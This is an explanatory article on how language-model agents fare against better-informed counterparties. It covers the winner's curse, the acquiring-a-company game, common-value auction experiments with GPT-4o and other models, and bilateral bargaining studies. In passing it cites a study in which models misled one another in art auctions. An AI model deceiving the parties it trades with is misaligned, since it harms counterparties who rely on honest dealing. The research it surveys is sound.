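# Do language-model agents lose to better-informed counterparties in auctions, trading and negotiation?

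## What does it mean to lose because the other side knows more?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to choose actions toward a goal as well as to write text. Some agents now buy, sell and bargain for companies and individuals. Liang and Xu (2026) describe several cases in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers. In Project Deal, a trial by the AI company Anthropic, employees let agents running on its model Claude trade their personal belongings without a person approving each step.

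The counterparty, the party on the other side of a deal, often knows something the agent does not. The owner of a used machine knows its defects, and a rival bidder may have a better survey of an oil field. Economists have studied how people lose money in such situations since the 1970s, and researchers have recently begun to run the same kinds of experiment on language models. Language-model bidders lose money in auctions much as people do, but in some bargaining experiments the better-informed side gets the worse price. These results conflict partly because experimenters measure losses against different benchmarks.

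### What the agent knows

Experimenters usually set up a trading agent with a written prompt. In the bargaining experiments in *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), the prompt gives the model a role (buyer or seller), an item, a short persona such as a budget-conscious shopper, the rules of the game and a price limit. It also gives either the counterparty's price limit or only the range from which the experimenters drew it. The model writes out some reasoning, then sends the counterparty a message along with an offer, an acceptance or a rejection. Private information is a fact relevant to the deal that only one party knows. The experimenters control it exactly by putting the fact in one party's prompt and leaving it out of the other's.

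An agent's price limit is its reservation price, meaning the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. The surplus from a deal is the buyer's reservation price minus the seller's, and the price determines how the two sides split it. In one of the scenarios, the agents trade a kilogram of rice, with a seller's limit between $1.20 and $2.10 and a buyer's limit between $2.10 and $3.00. If the limits are $1.50 and $2.50, a deal creates a surplus of $1.00, and any price between them leaves both sides better off. If the buyer's limit is below the seller's, no price suits both and the right outcome is no deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models sometimes fail to walk away in that situation.

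An oil tract is worth the same to every bidder, but none of them knows how much. Economists say that such an item has a common value. Each bidder has only a signal, a noisy private estimate such as a geologist's report. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) uses the oil example to explain why the winner is likely to be the bidder whose experts guessed too high. A winner who loses money by ignoring this has suffered the winner's curse.

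Adverse selection is the tendency of better-informed parties to accept a deal mainly when it is bad for the other side. In an equilibrium, every party updates its beliefs correctly and none can gain by changing only its own strategy.

### The acquiring-a-company game

*The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations* (Samuelson and Bazerman, 1984) gives the standard example of adverse selection between two parties. A buyer wants to take over a company. Its value to the owner, v, is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. The owner knows v, but the buyer knows only the range. The buyer would run the company better, so it is worth 1.5v to the buyer. The buyer makes a single bid, and the owner accepts if it is at least v.

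The company is always worth 50% more to the buyer than to the seller, so any sale would create a surplus. If the company is worth v to the seller, that surplus is 0.5v, or 25 on average. A bid of 60 seems safe because the company is worth 50 to the seller on average, and therefore 75 to the buyer, which would leave the buyer a profit of 15.

But the owner accepts 60 only when v is 60 or less. The companies the buyer gets at that price have an average value of 30, which makes them worth 45 to the buyer, so the buyer loses an average of 15 on each accepted bid. The owner accepts in 60 percent of cases, so the average loss across all bids, including rejected ones, is 9. The buyer still comes out ahead when v is between 40 and 60, which happens in one accepted bid out of three.

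The same steps work for any bid b up to 100:

- average v, if the owner accepts: b/2
- average worth to the buyer: 1.5 × b/2 = 0.75b
- average gain per accepted bid: 0.75b − b = −b/4
- average gain per bid: (b/100) × (−b/4) = −b²/400

Every bid above zero loses the buyer money on average, and the loss grows with the square of the bid. In equilibrium the buyer therefore bids zero and the company is never sold, although both sides could have gained from a sale at the right price.

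Most people bid far above zero. Thaler reports that more than 90 percent of Samuelson and Bazerman's subjects made a positive bid and a majority bid between 50 and 75, both among the 123 who played without money at stake and among the 66 who played for money. Practice helped very little. In a later experiment that Thaler describes, 69 business students played 20 rounds for money and saw the company's true value after each one. Five learned to bid 1 or less. The rest showed no sign of learning, and the average bid rose slowly toward the end.

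People overbid even when there is no seller, which suggests that the mistake doesn't come only from failing to think about the seller. In *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, Charness and Levin (2009) kept the arithmetic the same but replaced the seller with 100 face-down cards, numbered 0 to 99. Participants bid on one card and received 1.5 times its number if their bid was at least as high as the number. Average bids were between 29 and 39, depending on the instructions and the order of the tasks. The researchers then simplified the task so that a card could have only two values, and presented the possible bids as plain lotteries with stated odds. About 80 percent of people now chose correctly. Charness and Levin conclude that people find it hard to work out in advance what they could infer from an event such as "my bid succeeds".

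Even among people, knowing more did not automatically lead to profit, because better-informed players also made mistakes. According to excerpts from Samuelson and Bazerman's study on a blog, *winners curse in bilateral negotiations* (2018), informed sellers who could name a price did not take full advantage of what they knew.

### Loss from ignorance and loss from error

The buyer who bids 60 would like to know how much of the shortfall was avoidable. A fully informed buyer would see v, bid exactly v and gain 0.5v each time, an average of 25. The best that an uninformed buyer can do is 0. The buyer who bids 60 averages −9. The total shortfall is 34 points, and it has two parts:

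- loss from ignorance, the gap between what a fully informed agent would earn and the best that an agent with less information could earn: 25 − 0 = 25
- loss from error, the gap between the best result possible with the information the agent had and what it earned: 0 − (−9) = 9

*Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) makes the same division for prediction tasks and calls the parts the "information gap" and the "inference gap". Neither part can be negative as long as the environment stays fixed and the informed agent knows everything the uninformed agent knows. An informed agent can always ignore its extra knowledge, so the knowledge cannot lower its best result, and no actual player can beat the best rule available to it.

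The two losses have different remedies. Either better reasoning or a flat rule against bidding would save the buyer the 9 points, but only information, from a source such as an audit or a credible disclosure, could recover any of the 25. Nobody collects those 25 points, because an owner who receives no acceptable bid earns nothing. At a bid of 60, the owner gains an average of 18 points per bid, made up of the whole 9-point surplus from completed sales and the 9 points the buyer loses.

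A buyer who ignores what a seller's acceptance reveals about a company's value can bid too low as well as too high. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) revisits an experiment in which Charles Holt and Roger Sherman varied the range of company values. With values from $1.50 to $6.00, the best bid is $3.00, but this buyer bids about $3.56. With values from $0.50 to $1.00, the best bid is $1.00, but the buyer bids about $0.81 and misses good purchases. The mistake costs a little under 2 cents per bid in both designs. The buyer still earns almost 11 cents per bid on average, against a best possible 12.5, so the error reduces profit without making it negative. Holt and Sherman's human subjects overbid by even more in the first design and underbid by even more in the second.

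Loss from error can have more than one source. Economists call a buyer "cursed" if it knows how often the owner will accept each bid but still values every company at the overall average of 75. To this buyer, a bid of b seems to earn (b/100) × (75 − b) on average. This apparent gain peaks at about 14 with a bid of 37.5 and is only 9 with a bid of 60. A buyer who bids 60 with these beliefs makes two mistakes, one in valuing the company and another in choosing a bid. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) introduces a measure of the second kind of mistake. It compares a model's action with the best action under the model's own estimated beliefs, and it treats the value of knowing the true state as a separate quantity. An agent can do well on this comparison and still lose. For example, 37.5 is the best bid under the cursed buyer's beliefs, but it loses about 3.5 points on average.

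### When the counterparty responds

The split is easy in the company game because the owner's only sensible rule is to accept any bid of at least v, whatever the buyer's strategy. It is harder in most auctions and negotiations, where an agent's best possible result depends on how the other side plays, and the other side adjusts to the agent.

*Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (Chen, Eden and Wang, 2021) opens with the "wallet game", which shows the difficulty. Alice and Bob each have a wallet holding between $0 and $100, and each knows only their own amount. An auctioneer sells both wallets together to the higher bidder, who pays the lower bid. Alice has $30 and reckons that Bob's wallet holds $50 on average, so she bids $80.

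Suppose that Bob reasons in the same way and adds $50 to his own amount. Alice then wins only when he has less than $30. She pays $50 plus the contents of his wallet for $30 plus the contents of his wallet, and so loses $20 every time she wins. This happens in 30 percent of auctions, for an average loss of $6. She could have had $0 by staying out. Now suppose that Bob bids twice his own amount, which is the symmetric equilibrium strategy in this kind of auction. Alice's bid of $80 earns her $4 on average, and the best possible bid, $60, would earn $4.50. Her loss from error is $6 against one Bob and 50 cents against the other, although she has the same information and makes the same bid. (A look inside Bob's wallet would not raise her best result in either case, so there is no loss from ignorance here.)

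Bargaining adds a complication, since each offer changes what the counterparty does next. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of language-model negotiators, deals with this by replacing the agent's beliefs about its counterparty with correct ones and measuring how much the result improves. It then compares an agent that knows the counterparty's type with a player that follows the calculated best strategy. The resulting numbers can be negative, and they vary with the kind of counterparty. If correct beliefs bring little improvement, the agent may already have worked them out, they may be of little use against that counterparty, or the agent may not know how to use them to get a better price.

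Giving an agent more information and rerunning the negotiation has the same weakness. In the experiments of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, buyers running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 52 percent of the surplus when both sides knew both limits and 70 percent when the buyer did not know the seller's limit. Subtraction would give a loss from ignorance of minus 18 percentage points. That difference reflects changes in both parties' behavior, as the uninformed buyers held out for more and the sellers gave way.

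### Why consistent preferences do not prevent these losses

Philosophers and economists often defend rationality requirements with a money pump, a series of trades that takes money from an agent whose preferences are inconsistent. Suppose a trader prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a cent for each swap to a fruit it prefers. Anyone can sell this trader three swaps in a row that end with the original fruit, so the trader is certain to lose three cents. The seller doesn't need to know anything the trader doesn't, and an agent with consistent preferences can't be exploited this way.

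The buyer who bids 60 consistently prefers more money to less, but still loses money. The loss comes from a mistaken belief about what a company is worth when its owner, who knows v, accepts the bid. The buyer profits on some purchases but loses on average, whereas the pump causes a three-cent loss every time. The cursed players whom Cohen and Li describe do maximize expected utility. They have the right odds for what others will do and for the value of the item, but they treat the two as unrelated.

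The cursed buyer still shows a kind of inconsistency, in beliefs instead of preferences, because the rules said that the owner refuses any bid below v and the buyer did not use that fact. But a buyer whose beliefs and preferences are fully consistent can also lose. Suppose a buyer sincerely but wrongly believes that v lies between 60 and 100. Even after reasoning correctly about when the owner accepts, this buyer bids 100 and expects to gain 20. The true range starts at 0, so the bid loses 25 on average. A buyer with correct beliefs and perfect reasoning bids 0 and avoids that loss, but still misses the 25 points that an informed buyer would have earned.

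### Four benchmarks for a loss

Experiments on language models use four main benchmarks, and the same deal can be a loss on some but not on others. In the rice example, the seller's limit is $1.50 and the buyer's is $2.50. If only the seller knows both limits and they agree on $2.10, the buyer gains 40 cents and the seller gains 60. The table compares this deal with a bid of 0 in the company game.

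| Benchmark | Rice at $2.10 | Bid of 0 for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Negative profit | No loss: the buyer gains $0.40 | No loss: the buyer breaks even |
| Equal split of the surplus | Loss of $0.10 | Loss of 12.5 on average |
| Equilibrium share | No loss, if the seller could have made a final offer | No loss |
| Same agent with full information | Loss of about $0.12, at the 52 percent share of Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Loss of 25 on average |

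The most lenient test is whether an agent's profit is negative. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) applies this test to auctions, where winners lost money on average. When an agent knows its own limit, a single deal beyond that limit proves an error. Liang and Xu found contracts with a negative profit for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations between the weakest models they tested, and in none between the strongest. When the item's worth is uncertain, only average profit is informative, because a sound bid can lose money by chance. For example, the best bid in Holt and Sherman's first design is $3.00, which loses 75 cents if the company has the lowest possible value.

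An equal split gives each side half of the surplus. In simple price bargaining, this is also the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for two parties in symmetrical positions. It is easy to compute, but it does not depend on what each side knows. An agent that gets less than half may have lacked information, but it may also have been impatient or too polite.

The equilibrium share does account for what each side knows. If the seller of the rice knows the buyer's limit and can make one final offer, the seller will ask for nearly $2.50, and a buyer who pays only $2.10 has done well. This benchmark depends heavily on the rules of the game and assumes that both sides play their equilibrium strategies. Liang and Xu calculated it for a buyer who knows the demand for a product and a seller who does not. In their equilibrium, bargaining should take about 1.25 rounds, but the language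 models averaged 2.98. In the versions of the game where delay reduces the surplus, the extra rounds used up between 21 and 34 percent of the possible surplus, a loss that does not show up in how the two sides divided the price.

Comparing an agent with a fully informed version of itself comes closest to measuring how much it lost by knowing less. The result depends on whom the experimenters inform, because a buyer who alone learns the seller's limit is in a different position from one in a negotiation where both sides know both limits. The 52 percent in the table comes from the second arrangement.

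## Do language-model bidders fall for the winner's curse?

In the acquiring-a-company game, the owner knows the one fact that the buyer lacks. A bidder in a common-value auction can lose money even when no one is that well informed. Every bidder has an equally good signal, and the seller may know nothing about the item. The information each bidder lacks is spread across the other bidders, and the seller collects whatever the winner overpays.

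Language models overpay in these auctions, and by more as the number of bidders grows. Experimenters have interpreted this as the winner's curse. The evidence for that interpretation is weaker than the evidence for the losses, because in the most detailed experiment a bidder could also lose money through a simpler mistake.

### Why the highest signal is usually too high

Suppose an item is worth $100 and each bidder's signal is equally likely to fall anywhere from $88 to $112. Each signal is right on average, but the bidder with the highest one usually wins. The highest signal averages $107.20 with four bidders and $109 with seven.

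A bidder who wins should therefore treat its own signal as the highest of the n signals in the auction. If x is that signal and ε is the largest possible error, the item is worth on average

x − ((n − 1)/(n + 1)) × ε

John Kagel and Dan Levin ran the standard experiments on this kind of auction in the 1980s. With ε = 12, the correction is (3/5) × 12 = 7.2 for four bidders and (6/8) × 12 = 9 for seven. Having more bidders is a reason to lower the estimate further, although a bidder who wants to beat six rivals may feel pressure to raise it.

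In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. If every bidder subtracts exactly this correction from its signal, the winner breaks even on average, so a bidder who wants a profit has to bid lower. A bidder who subtracts the full $12 never loses money, because the item is always worth at least the signal minus $12. If all the bidders do this, the winner's average profit is $4.80 with four bidders and $3 with seven. A bidder can also avoid losses by not bidding, so a negative average profit in such an auction is due entirely to error.

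In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If everyone bids their signal, the winner among four bidders pays $102.40 on average and loses $2.40, and the winner among seven pays $106 and loses $6. The winner among three breaks even on average, because they pay the middle signal, which is right on average. Under first-price rules, the same bids would lose the winner an average of $7.20 among four and $9 among seven, so smaller losses in second-price auctions don't show that the bidders reasoned better.

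With one signal, a bidder can narrow the value to a $24 range. With all seven, it could rule out any value more than $12 below the highest signal or more than $12 above the lowest, which would narrow the range to $6 on average. Each bidder's rivals hold most of this information between them, and the bidder learns a little of it by winning.

### Bidders who ignore what winning implies

The idea of a cursed buyer comes from cursed equilibrium, a model that Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2005. In an auction, cursed bidders predict their rivals' bids correctly but ignore what those bids imply about the item's value. A fully cursed bidder with a signal of $107 still values the item at $107 after learning that everyone else bid less.

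The model also allows for partial mistakes. Its single parameter, χ, runs from 0 to 1, as Chen and colleagues describe it. A bidder's perceived payoff is χ times the payoff it would expect if its rivals' bids were unrelated to their signals, plus (1 − χ) times the payoff it should expect. In the four-bidder example, a fully rational winner (χ = 0) takes $7.20 off its estimate, a half-cursed winner $3.60 and a fully cursed winner nothing. A bidder can therefore lower its bids somewhat and still suffer from the curse.

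Cohen and Li point out a tension in this model. Bidders with enough experience to know how their rivals bid should also have noticed that they keep losing money. Among people, the curse weakens slowly with experience. It persists despite high stakes and moderate practice, and fades only among very experienced players. In a 1989 laboratory experiment, managers of construction firms who bid for contracts in their daily work did no better than students. The experimenters suspected that the managers relied at work on rules of thumb from their own trade and did not apply them in the new setting.

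Cohen and Li's own theory keeps the faulty inference but drops the assumption that bidders have learned how others play. This suits a language model that receives the rules of one auction and no record of earlier ones. The theory also treats the curse as an error of inference rather than a false belief about rivals. Cohen and Li cite a 2025 experiment in which people bid against computer players that copied their own past bids. The results count against the idea that cursed bidders literally hold wrong beliefs about how others behave.

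### Auctions between copies of the same model

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, tested whether language models could stand in for people in auction experiments. In their first version, OpenAI's GPT-4 models bid in second-price auctions with two to six bidders. The item was worth between 20 and 79, and the bidders' signals of its value could be off by up to 20 in either direction. They played 15 rounds and saw the results of each. The winner's median profit fell as the number of bidders rose, and it was more often negative in the larger auctions. The bidders used their signals sensibly as estimates but did not allow for the winner probably having the highest signal.

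The September 2026 version of the study, now titled *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, covers five models. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash are large models that answer without extended reasoning. GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Meta's Llama-3-8B is much smaller than the others. Each auction pitted copies of one model against each other, usually three at a time.

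In the revised common-value auctions, the experimenters drew the item's value from a narrower range, 20 to 29, and again let the signals miss by up to 20. They told the model both ranges, gave it a "perceived value" and explained that this was a noisy measurement of a value that was the same for everyone. They also told it that its top priority was to maximize its expected profit and that it could bid only once. The model wrote a plan of up to 100 words and then named a bid. The bidders could not message each other, so they had no chance to mislead one another as models did in the art auctions of *Do Language Models Deceive?*.

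For comparison, the researchers ran private-value auctions, in which each bidder knows exactly what the item is worth to it and these values differ between bidders. The table gives the average distance from the theoretical benchmark, in percent. Shah and colleagues reconstructed the human figures from published summaries of earlier experiments.

| Auction | People | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama-3-8B |
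|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 30.2 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 54.1 | 53.7 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 14.8 | 40.6 | 30.9 | 27.2 | 32.3 |
| First-price, private value | 24.8 | 0.1 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 24.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, private value | 5.7 | 0.2 | 8.7 | 3.0 | 9.7 | 54.9 |

The common-value figures for GPT-4o come from 96 first-price and 92 second-price auctions, and those for each of the other models from only 29 or 30 auctions of each kind. The private-value figures come from 270 to 285 bids for GPT-4o and 87 to 90 for the others. The common-value deviations are on a different scale, so comparing figures within a row is safer than comparing the first row with the third.

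In a separate set of auctions, GPT-4o again bid against copies of itself, with four to seven bidders, and the researchers recorded the winner's profit to measure what the mistakes cost.

| Bidders | First-price: average profit | First-price: winners in profit | Second-price: average profit | Second-price: winners in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | +1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | +0.07 | 46% |
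| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

The average winner lost money at every auction size under first-price rules, but only with six or seven bidders under second-price rules. Almost all of the decline in winners' results had occurred by the sixth bidder, and adding a seventh made no measurable difference under either set of rules.

Shah and colleagues compare these results with Kagel and Levin's human bidders, who lost about $1.68 per win with four bidders and $3.68 with seven. Losses grew by a factor of about 2.2 for both people and GPT-4o. The absolute amounts are harder to compare because they depend on how noisy the signals are. The two versions of the paper describe the human evidence differently. According to the 2025 version, the winner's curse barely affects people in groups of three or four, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of $1.68 among four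 bidders.

### Is the winner's curse really the cause?

The correction formula applies to a bidder with signal x only if every value from x − ε to x + ε is possible. In the 2025 version this was true for signals between 40 and 59, about a third of all draws. With the revised numbers it is never true, because the possible values span only 9 points, while a signal can be off by up to 20 in either direction.

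A bidder in the revised auctions should ignore most signals, because every value from 20 to 29 is equally likely to produce any given signal between 9 and 40. A bidder who receives a signal of 12 or 38 should still expect the item to be worth 24.5. Signals in this range make up 77.5 percent of the total, and only signals outside it narrow down the value. After a signal of 45, for example, the item must be worth at least 25.

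Winning should still lower a bidder's estimate, but only slightly. If a bidder with a signal of 40 wins because its six rivals all have lower signals, its estimate should drop from 24.5 to about 23.4. With the usual three bidders, the drop is only about 0.4. The formula for seven bidders would subtract 15 from any signal, so a bidder with a signal of 49 would value the item at 34, although that signal is possible only if the item is worth 29.

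The prompt gives the range of values, so any bid above 29 is a mistake, even for a bidder who has no rivals and has never heard of the winner's curse. A model that bids 33 on a signal of 40 has bid below its signal, perhaps to correct for winners' tendency to overpay, but its bid still exceeds a limit given in its instructions.

Shah and colleagues do not restate the range of values for the profit table, but they write that they followed Kagel and Levin's design and held the environment fixed as they varied the number of bidders. If they used the narrow range, the item was worth 24.5 on average, and the average winning bid in the first-price auctions was about 27.0 with four bidders, 28.9 with five, 30.0 with six and 30.1 with seven. In that case, the averages for six and seven bidders were above the item's highest possible value, and GPT-4o lost money largely because it gave more weight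 to its signal than to the stated limits.

If the item's value could fall anywhere in a wide range, the same losses would look like a true winner's curse. The explanations are hard to tell apart, as illustrated by two simple bidding rules, each with one number chosen to fit the results. Under the first, the range is wide, signals can be off by 12 and everyone bids 3.5 below their signal. Under the second, the item is worth 20 to 29, signals can be off by 20 and everyone bids three quarters of their signal.

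| Winner's average profit, first-price | 4 bidders | 5 bidders | 6 bidders | 7 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.54 | −4.40 | −5.46 | −5.55 |
| Signal minus 3.5, wide range | −3.7 | −4.5 | −5.1 | −5.5 |
| Three quarters of the signal, range 20 to 29 | −2.9 | −3.9 | −4.6 | −5.1 |

Both rules come within about a point of the results. Under either rule, losses grow with the number of bidders, even if bidders don't become more aggressive, because the highest of seven signals is on average higher than the highest of four. The growing losses are therefore consistent with either mistake by GPT-4o. The spread of the profits is weak evidence for the wide range and a real winner's curse. With four bidders, the standard deviation was 3.87, compared with 3.9 under the first rule and 4.9 under the second. But a model that held back its highest bids could have produced the smaller spread in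 the narrow range too.

The 2025 version is better evidence on this point because its values covered a wide range and its bidders did not lower their bids at all to account for the winner's curse, but it covers only second-price auctions and older models.

The percentages in the first table have a related problem. For first-price common-value auctions, the paper prints the standard equilibrium bid, which is

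x − ε + Y, where Y = (2ε/(n + 1)) × exp(−(n/(2ε)) × (x − L − ε))

and L is the lowest possible value. This formula, too, holds only for signals at least ε away from both ends of the range. With three bidders and the narrow range, a bidder with a signal of 40 would bid 30. A bidder with a signal of 20 would bid about 45. Both bids are too high for an item that is worth 29 at most. A second formula, which appears to be meant for second-price auctions, sets the bid equal to the signal, and that is exactly what a fully cursed bidder would do. Elsewhere the paper describes its common-value deviations as based on profits, so it is uncertain how far the percentages depend on these formulas. If they do, a model could score well by bidding badly.

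### Does a reasoning model do better?

GPT-5-mini came closest to the benchmark in both kinds of common-value auction. It deviated about half as much as the other four models under first-price rules, and it was the only model to deviate less than people did. In private-value auctions it bid almost perfectly.

The near-perfect bids are less impressive than they look, because a model can get them from a one-line textbook rule once it recognizes the auction. In a first-price auction with three bidders and private values that are equally likely to fall anywhere from zero to some maximum, the equilibrium bid is two thirds of the bidder's own value. In a second-price auction with private values, the best bid is the value itself. In a common-value auction, the bidder has to reason in several steps from the range, the noise and the number of rivals, and the narrow range makes the textbook answer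 wrong. The rise in deviation from almost zero to 30 percent could mean that GPT-5-mini knew the simple rules but could not work out the harder case. It could also mean that it worked out a sensible bid that the benchmark marked as wrong.

The size of GPT-5-mini's lead over GPT-4o is also uncertain. GPT-4o deviated by 60 percent at the main setting of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. It deviated by 39 percent at a lower temperature and 43 percent at a higher one, each over 30 auctions. GPT-5-mini's lead ranges from 9 to 30 points depending on the temperature used for GPT-4o, which has nothing to do with reasoning. The researchers measured winners' profits only for GPT-4o, so their results do not show whether GPT-5-mini lost money.

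Extended reasoning clearly helps models in auctions with a known solution. It also seems to help in common-value auctions, but the evidence comes from 30 auctions of each kind and depends on a doubtful benchmark.

### Can bidders learn from their losses?

*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, reports on common-value auctions with ChatGPT and DeepSeek as bidders. Simulated bidders, some of which followed the equilibrium strategy, stood in for human competitors. When their signals were high, both language models lowered their bids somewhat but still bid too aggressively and suffered from the winner's curse. When their signals were low, they made little allowance for the chance that they were underestimating the item's value.

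Overbidding at high signals is consistent with the winner's curse, but also with a bidder relying too heavily on its own signal. In the wide-range auctions of Shah and colleagues, a signal of 90 means the item is worth between 70 and 79, and a signal of 10 means it is worth between 20 and 30. A careful bidder would lower the first estimate and raise the second even without considering its rivals. A model that did neither would overbid at the top of the range and underbid at the bottom, much as ChatGPT and DeepSeek did.

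Lower bids also don't prove that a model understands what winning implies. GPT-4o also bids low in second-price auctions with private values, where bidding below one's own value can only lose a profitable win. In Shah and colleagues' auctions of this kind, 81 percent of the bids that missed the benchmark were below the bidder's value. A model that habitually bids below its signal would suffer less from the winner's curse even if it didn't understand it.

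The workshop paper also found that the curse became less severe when the models could see the outcomes of earlier auctions. Shah and colleagues found no such improvement when GPT-4o played 15 rounds. In first-price auctions, its deviation was 25.23 percent over the first five rounds and 25.24 percent over the last five. In second-price auctions, it rose from 12.8 to 14.5 percent, a difference small enough to be chance.

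These findings are consistent because Shah and colleagues tested learning with private values. A bidder who knows its value and bids below it never sees a loss. If it bids 40 for an item worth 45 when 30 would have been enough, it sees a gain of 5 and has to work out that it could have gained 15. In a common-value auction, a winner who overpays sees a loss, which is a much clearer sign that something is wrong, even if the bidder can't tell what.

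Most students who played the acquiring-a-company game 20 times did not learn to avoid the winner's curse from their losses alone, and some models may not either. In the first version of Shah and colleagues' study, GPT-4 bidders in common-value auctions saw their profits and losses after each of 15 rounds, yet winners still often lost money in the larger auctions. Those results pool early and late rounds, so the bidders may have improved over time.

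A model that does improve may have learned only to bid less. Its weights, the numbers set by training, do not change during these experiments, so it learns only from the record of past auctions in its prompt and loses what it learned if that record is removed. Even with the record, a model that has learned to subtract the right amount against three rivals will subtract too little against six, unless it understands why the amount depends on the number of rivals.

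### Bidding against models that overbid

According to *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, the equilibrium strategy may no longer be the other bidders' best response when language models bid aggressively, and larger auctions and noisier signals weaken it further.

The wallet game shows how this can happen. Alice has $30 in her wallet, and in equilibrium she bids $60. If Bob naively bids $50 more than his own wallet holds, Alice wins only when he has less than $10. She then pays Bob's amount plus $50 for a prize worth his amount plus $30, so she loses $20. This happens in one auction out of ten, for an average loss of $2, and she would do better to stay out. Alice reasons correctly about the rules, but she loses money because she assumes that Bob reasons as well as she does.

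A well-designed agent needs to anticipate how its rivals will bid and allow for the likelihood that, if it wins, it has overestimated the item's value. If it expects its rivals to overbid, it should bid less, win less often and let them take the losses. The seller gains from overbidding even if it knows nothing the bidders don't.

### Tests that are still missing

There appear to be no published common-value auction experiments with the leading models of 2026. The profit figures come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the only reasoning model in the panel is a small one from August 2025. Newer models may well recognize that they shouldn't bid 30 for an item worth at most 29. Testing whether they also adjust their bids for what winning implies about the item's value would require an auction with a wide range of values, enough rivals to make the correction large, and profits recorded for every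 model.

No experiment appears to have measured how much language-model bidders lose when one rival has much better information, such as an oil company that already owns a well next to the tract on sale. An uninformed bidder in such an auction would tend to win when its rival thought the price too high. The buyer in the acquiring-a-company game faces the same problem when the owner accepts its offer. The auctions tested so far also measure only how well a model handles information that nobody holds in full. They show that a model can lose money even when no opponent is better informed, so a loss to a better-informed opponent does not by itself prove that the opponent's knowledge caused it.

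## Does the better-informed side win when language models bargain over a price?

Two agents haggling over a kilogram of rice each know exactly what it is worth to them, whereas an auction bidder may not know what the item is worth. The only private information is how far each agent will go on price. A buyer who never pays more than its limit therefore can't lose money, however much the seller knows. The worst it can do is get a small share of the surplus or no deal.

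In the most direct experiment on this question, the uninformed side got the larger share with every model. In two other experiments, sellers who knew the buyer's limit sometimes used that knowledge to get a better price. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in who makes the offers and what an agent loses when the counterparty rejects one.

### Theory favors whoever makes the last offer

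In the rice example, an informed seller who can make one final offer gets nearly the whole surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues predict that the informed side will win, partly on the basis of this case, which the economist William Samuelson analyzed in 1984. They also cite a 1986 model by Sanford Grossman and Motty Perry, in which an informed party shows the strength of its position by delaying agreement.

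The prediction changes if the uninformed side makes the final offer. Suppose the buyer's limit is $2.50 and it knows only that the seller's is equally likely to lie anywhere from $1.20 to $2.10. If it can make a single offer p in that range, its average gain is

(2.50 − p) × (p − 1.20)/0.90

The buyer's best offer is $1.85, which the seller accepts in 72 percent of cases. The buyer then gains an average of 47 cents per offer and the seller only 23 cents, although the seller knows more. For example, a seller with a limit of $1.50 would accept and keep 35 cents of a $1.00 surplus. The buyer still does worse by not knowing the seller's limit, because a buyer who knew it would offer exactly that amount and gain 85 cents on average.

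When both sides name a price at the same time, theory doesn't predict which side will get the better deal. For example, the seller might accept no less than $1.50 and the buyer pay no more than $2.50. If both expect a price of $1.80, the buyer loses the deal by offering less and pays more than it had to by offering more. The seller is in the same position, so neither side gains by changing its offer alone. The same is true of $2.20 or any other price between the limits.

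### The uninformed side got the better price

Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-9B. The two Claude models ran without extended reasoning, and the other three are reasoning models. Each model played both buyer and seller.

The agents traded ten goods, such as bread, salt and canned tuna, with limits between 60 cents and $5. In each round, both agents sent a message and named a price at the same time. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. In one negotiation over salt, the buyer offered $1.20 in the same round that the seller came down to 95 cents, so the price was $1.075. If they had not traded after six rounds, both earned nothing.

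The researchers ran 80 negotiations per model in each of four information conditions, and at least 97.5 percent ended in a deal. The table shows the seller's share of the surplus minus the buyer's. Zero is an equal split, and a negative number means the buyer did better.

| Model | Both know both limits | Only the seller knows both | Only the buyer knows both | Each knows only its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
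| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.04 | −0.41 | +0.36 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.13 | −0.41 | +0.29 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.08 | −0.33 | +0.25 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.00 | −0.19 | +0.33 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.14 | −0.17 | +0.30 | +0.19 |

Suppose the seller's limit is $1.50, the buyer's is $2.50, and only the seller knows both. An equal split would put the price at $2.00. Claude Sonnet 4.6's prices were on average 21 percent of the surplus below the midpoint, which would be $1.79 here. The uninformed buyer would gain 71 cents and the informed seller 29 cents. If only the buyer knows both limits, the model's average price would be about $2.18, and the uninformed seller would gain 68 cents.

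Agents seem to have done worse when they learned the counterparty's limit. When neither side knew the other's limit, sellers got between 46 and 60 percent of the surplus, depending on the model. When only the seller learned the other side's limit, its share fell by 15 to 19 percentage points. Buyers who learned the seller's limit also got a smaller share, with losses ranging from 6 points for Qwen3.5-9B to 21 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

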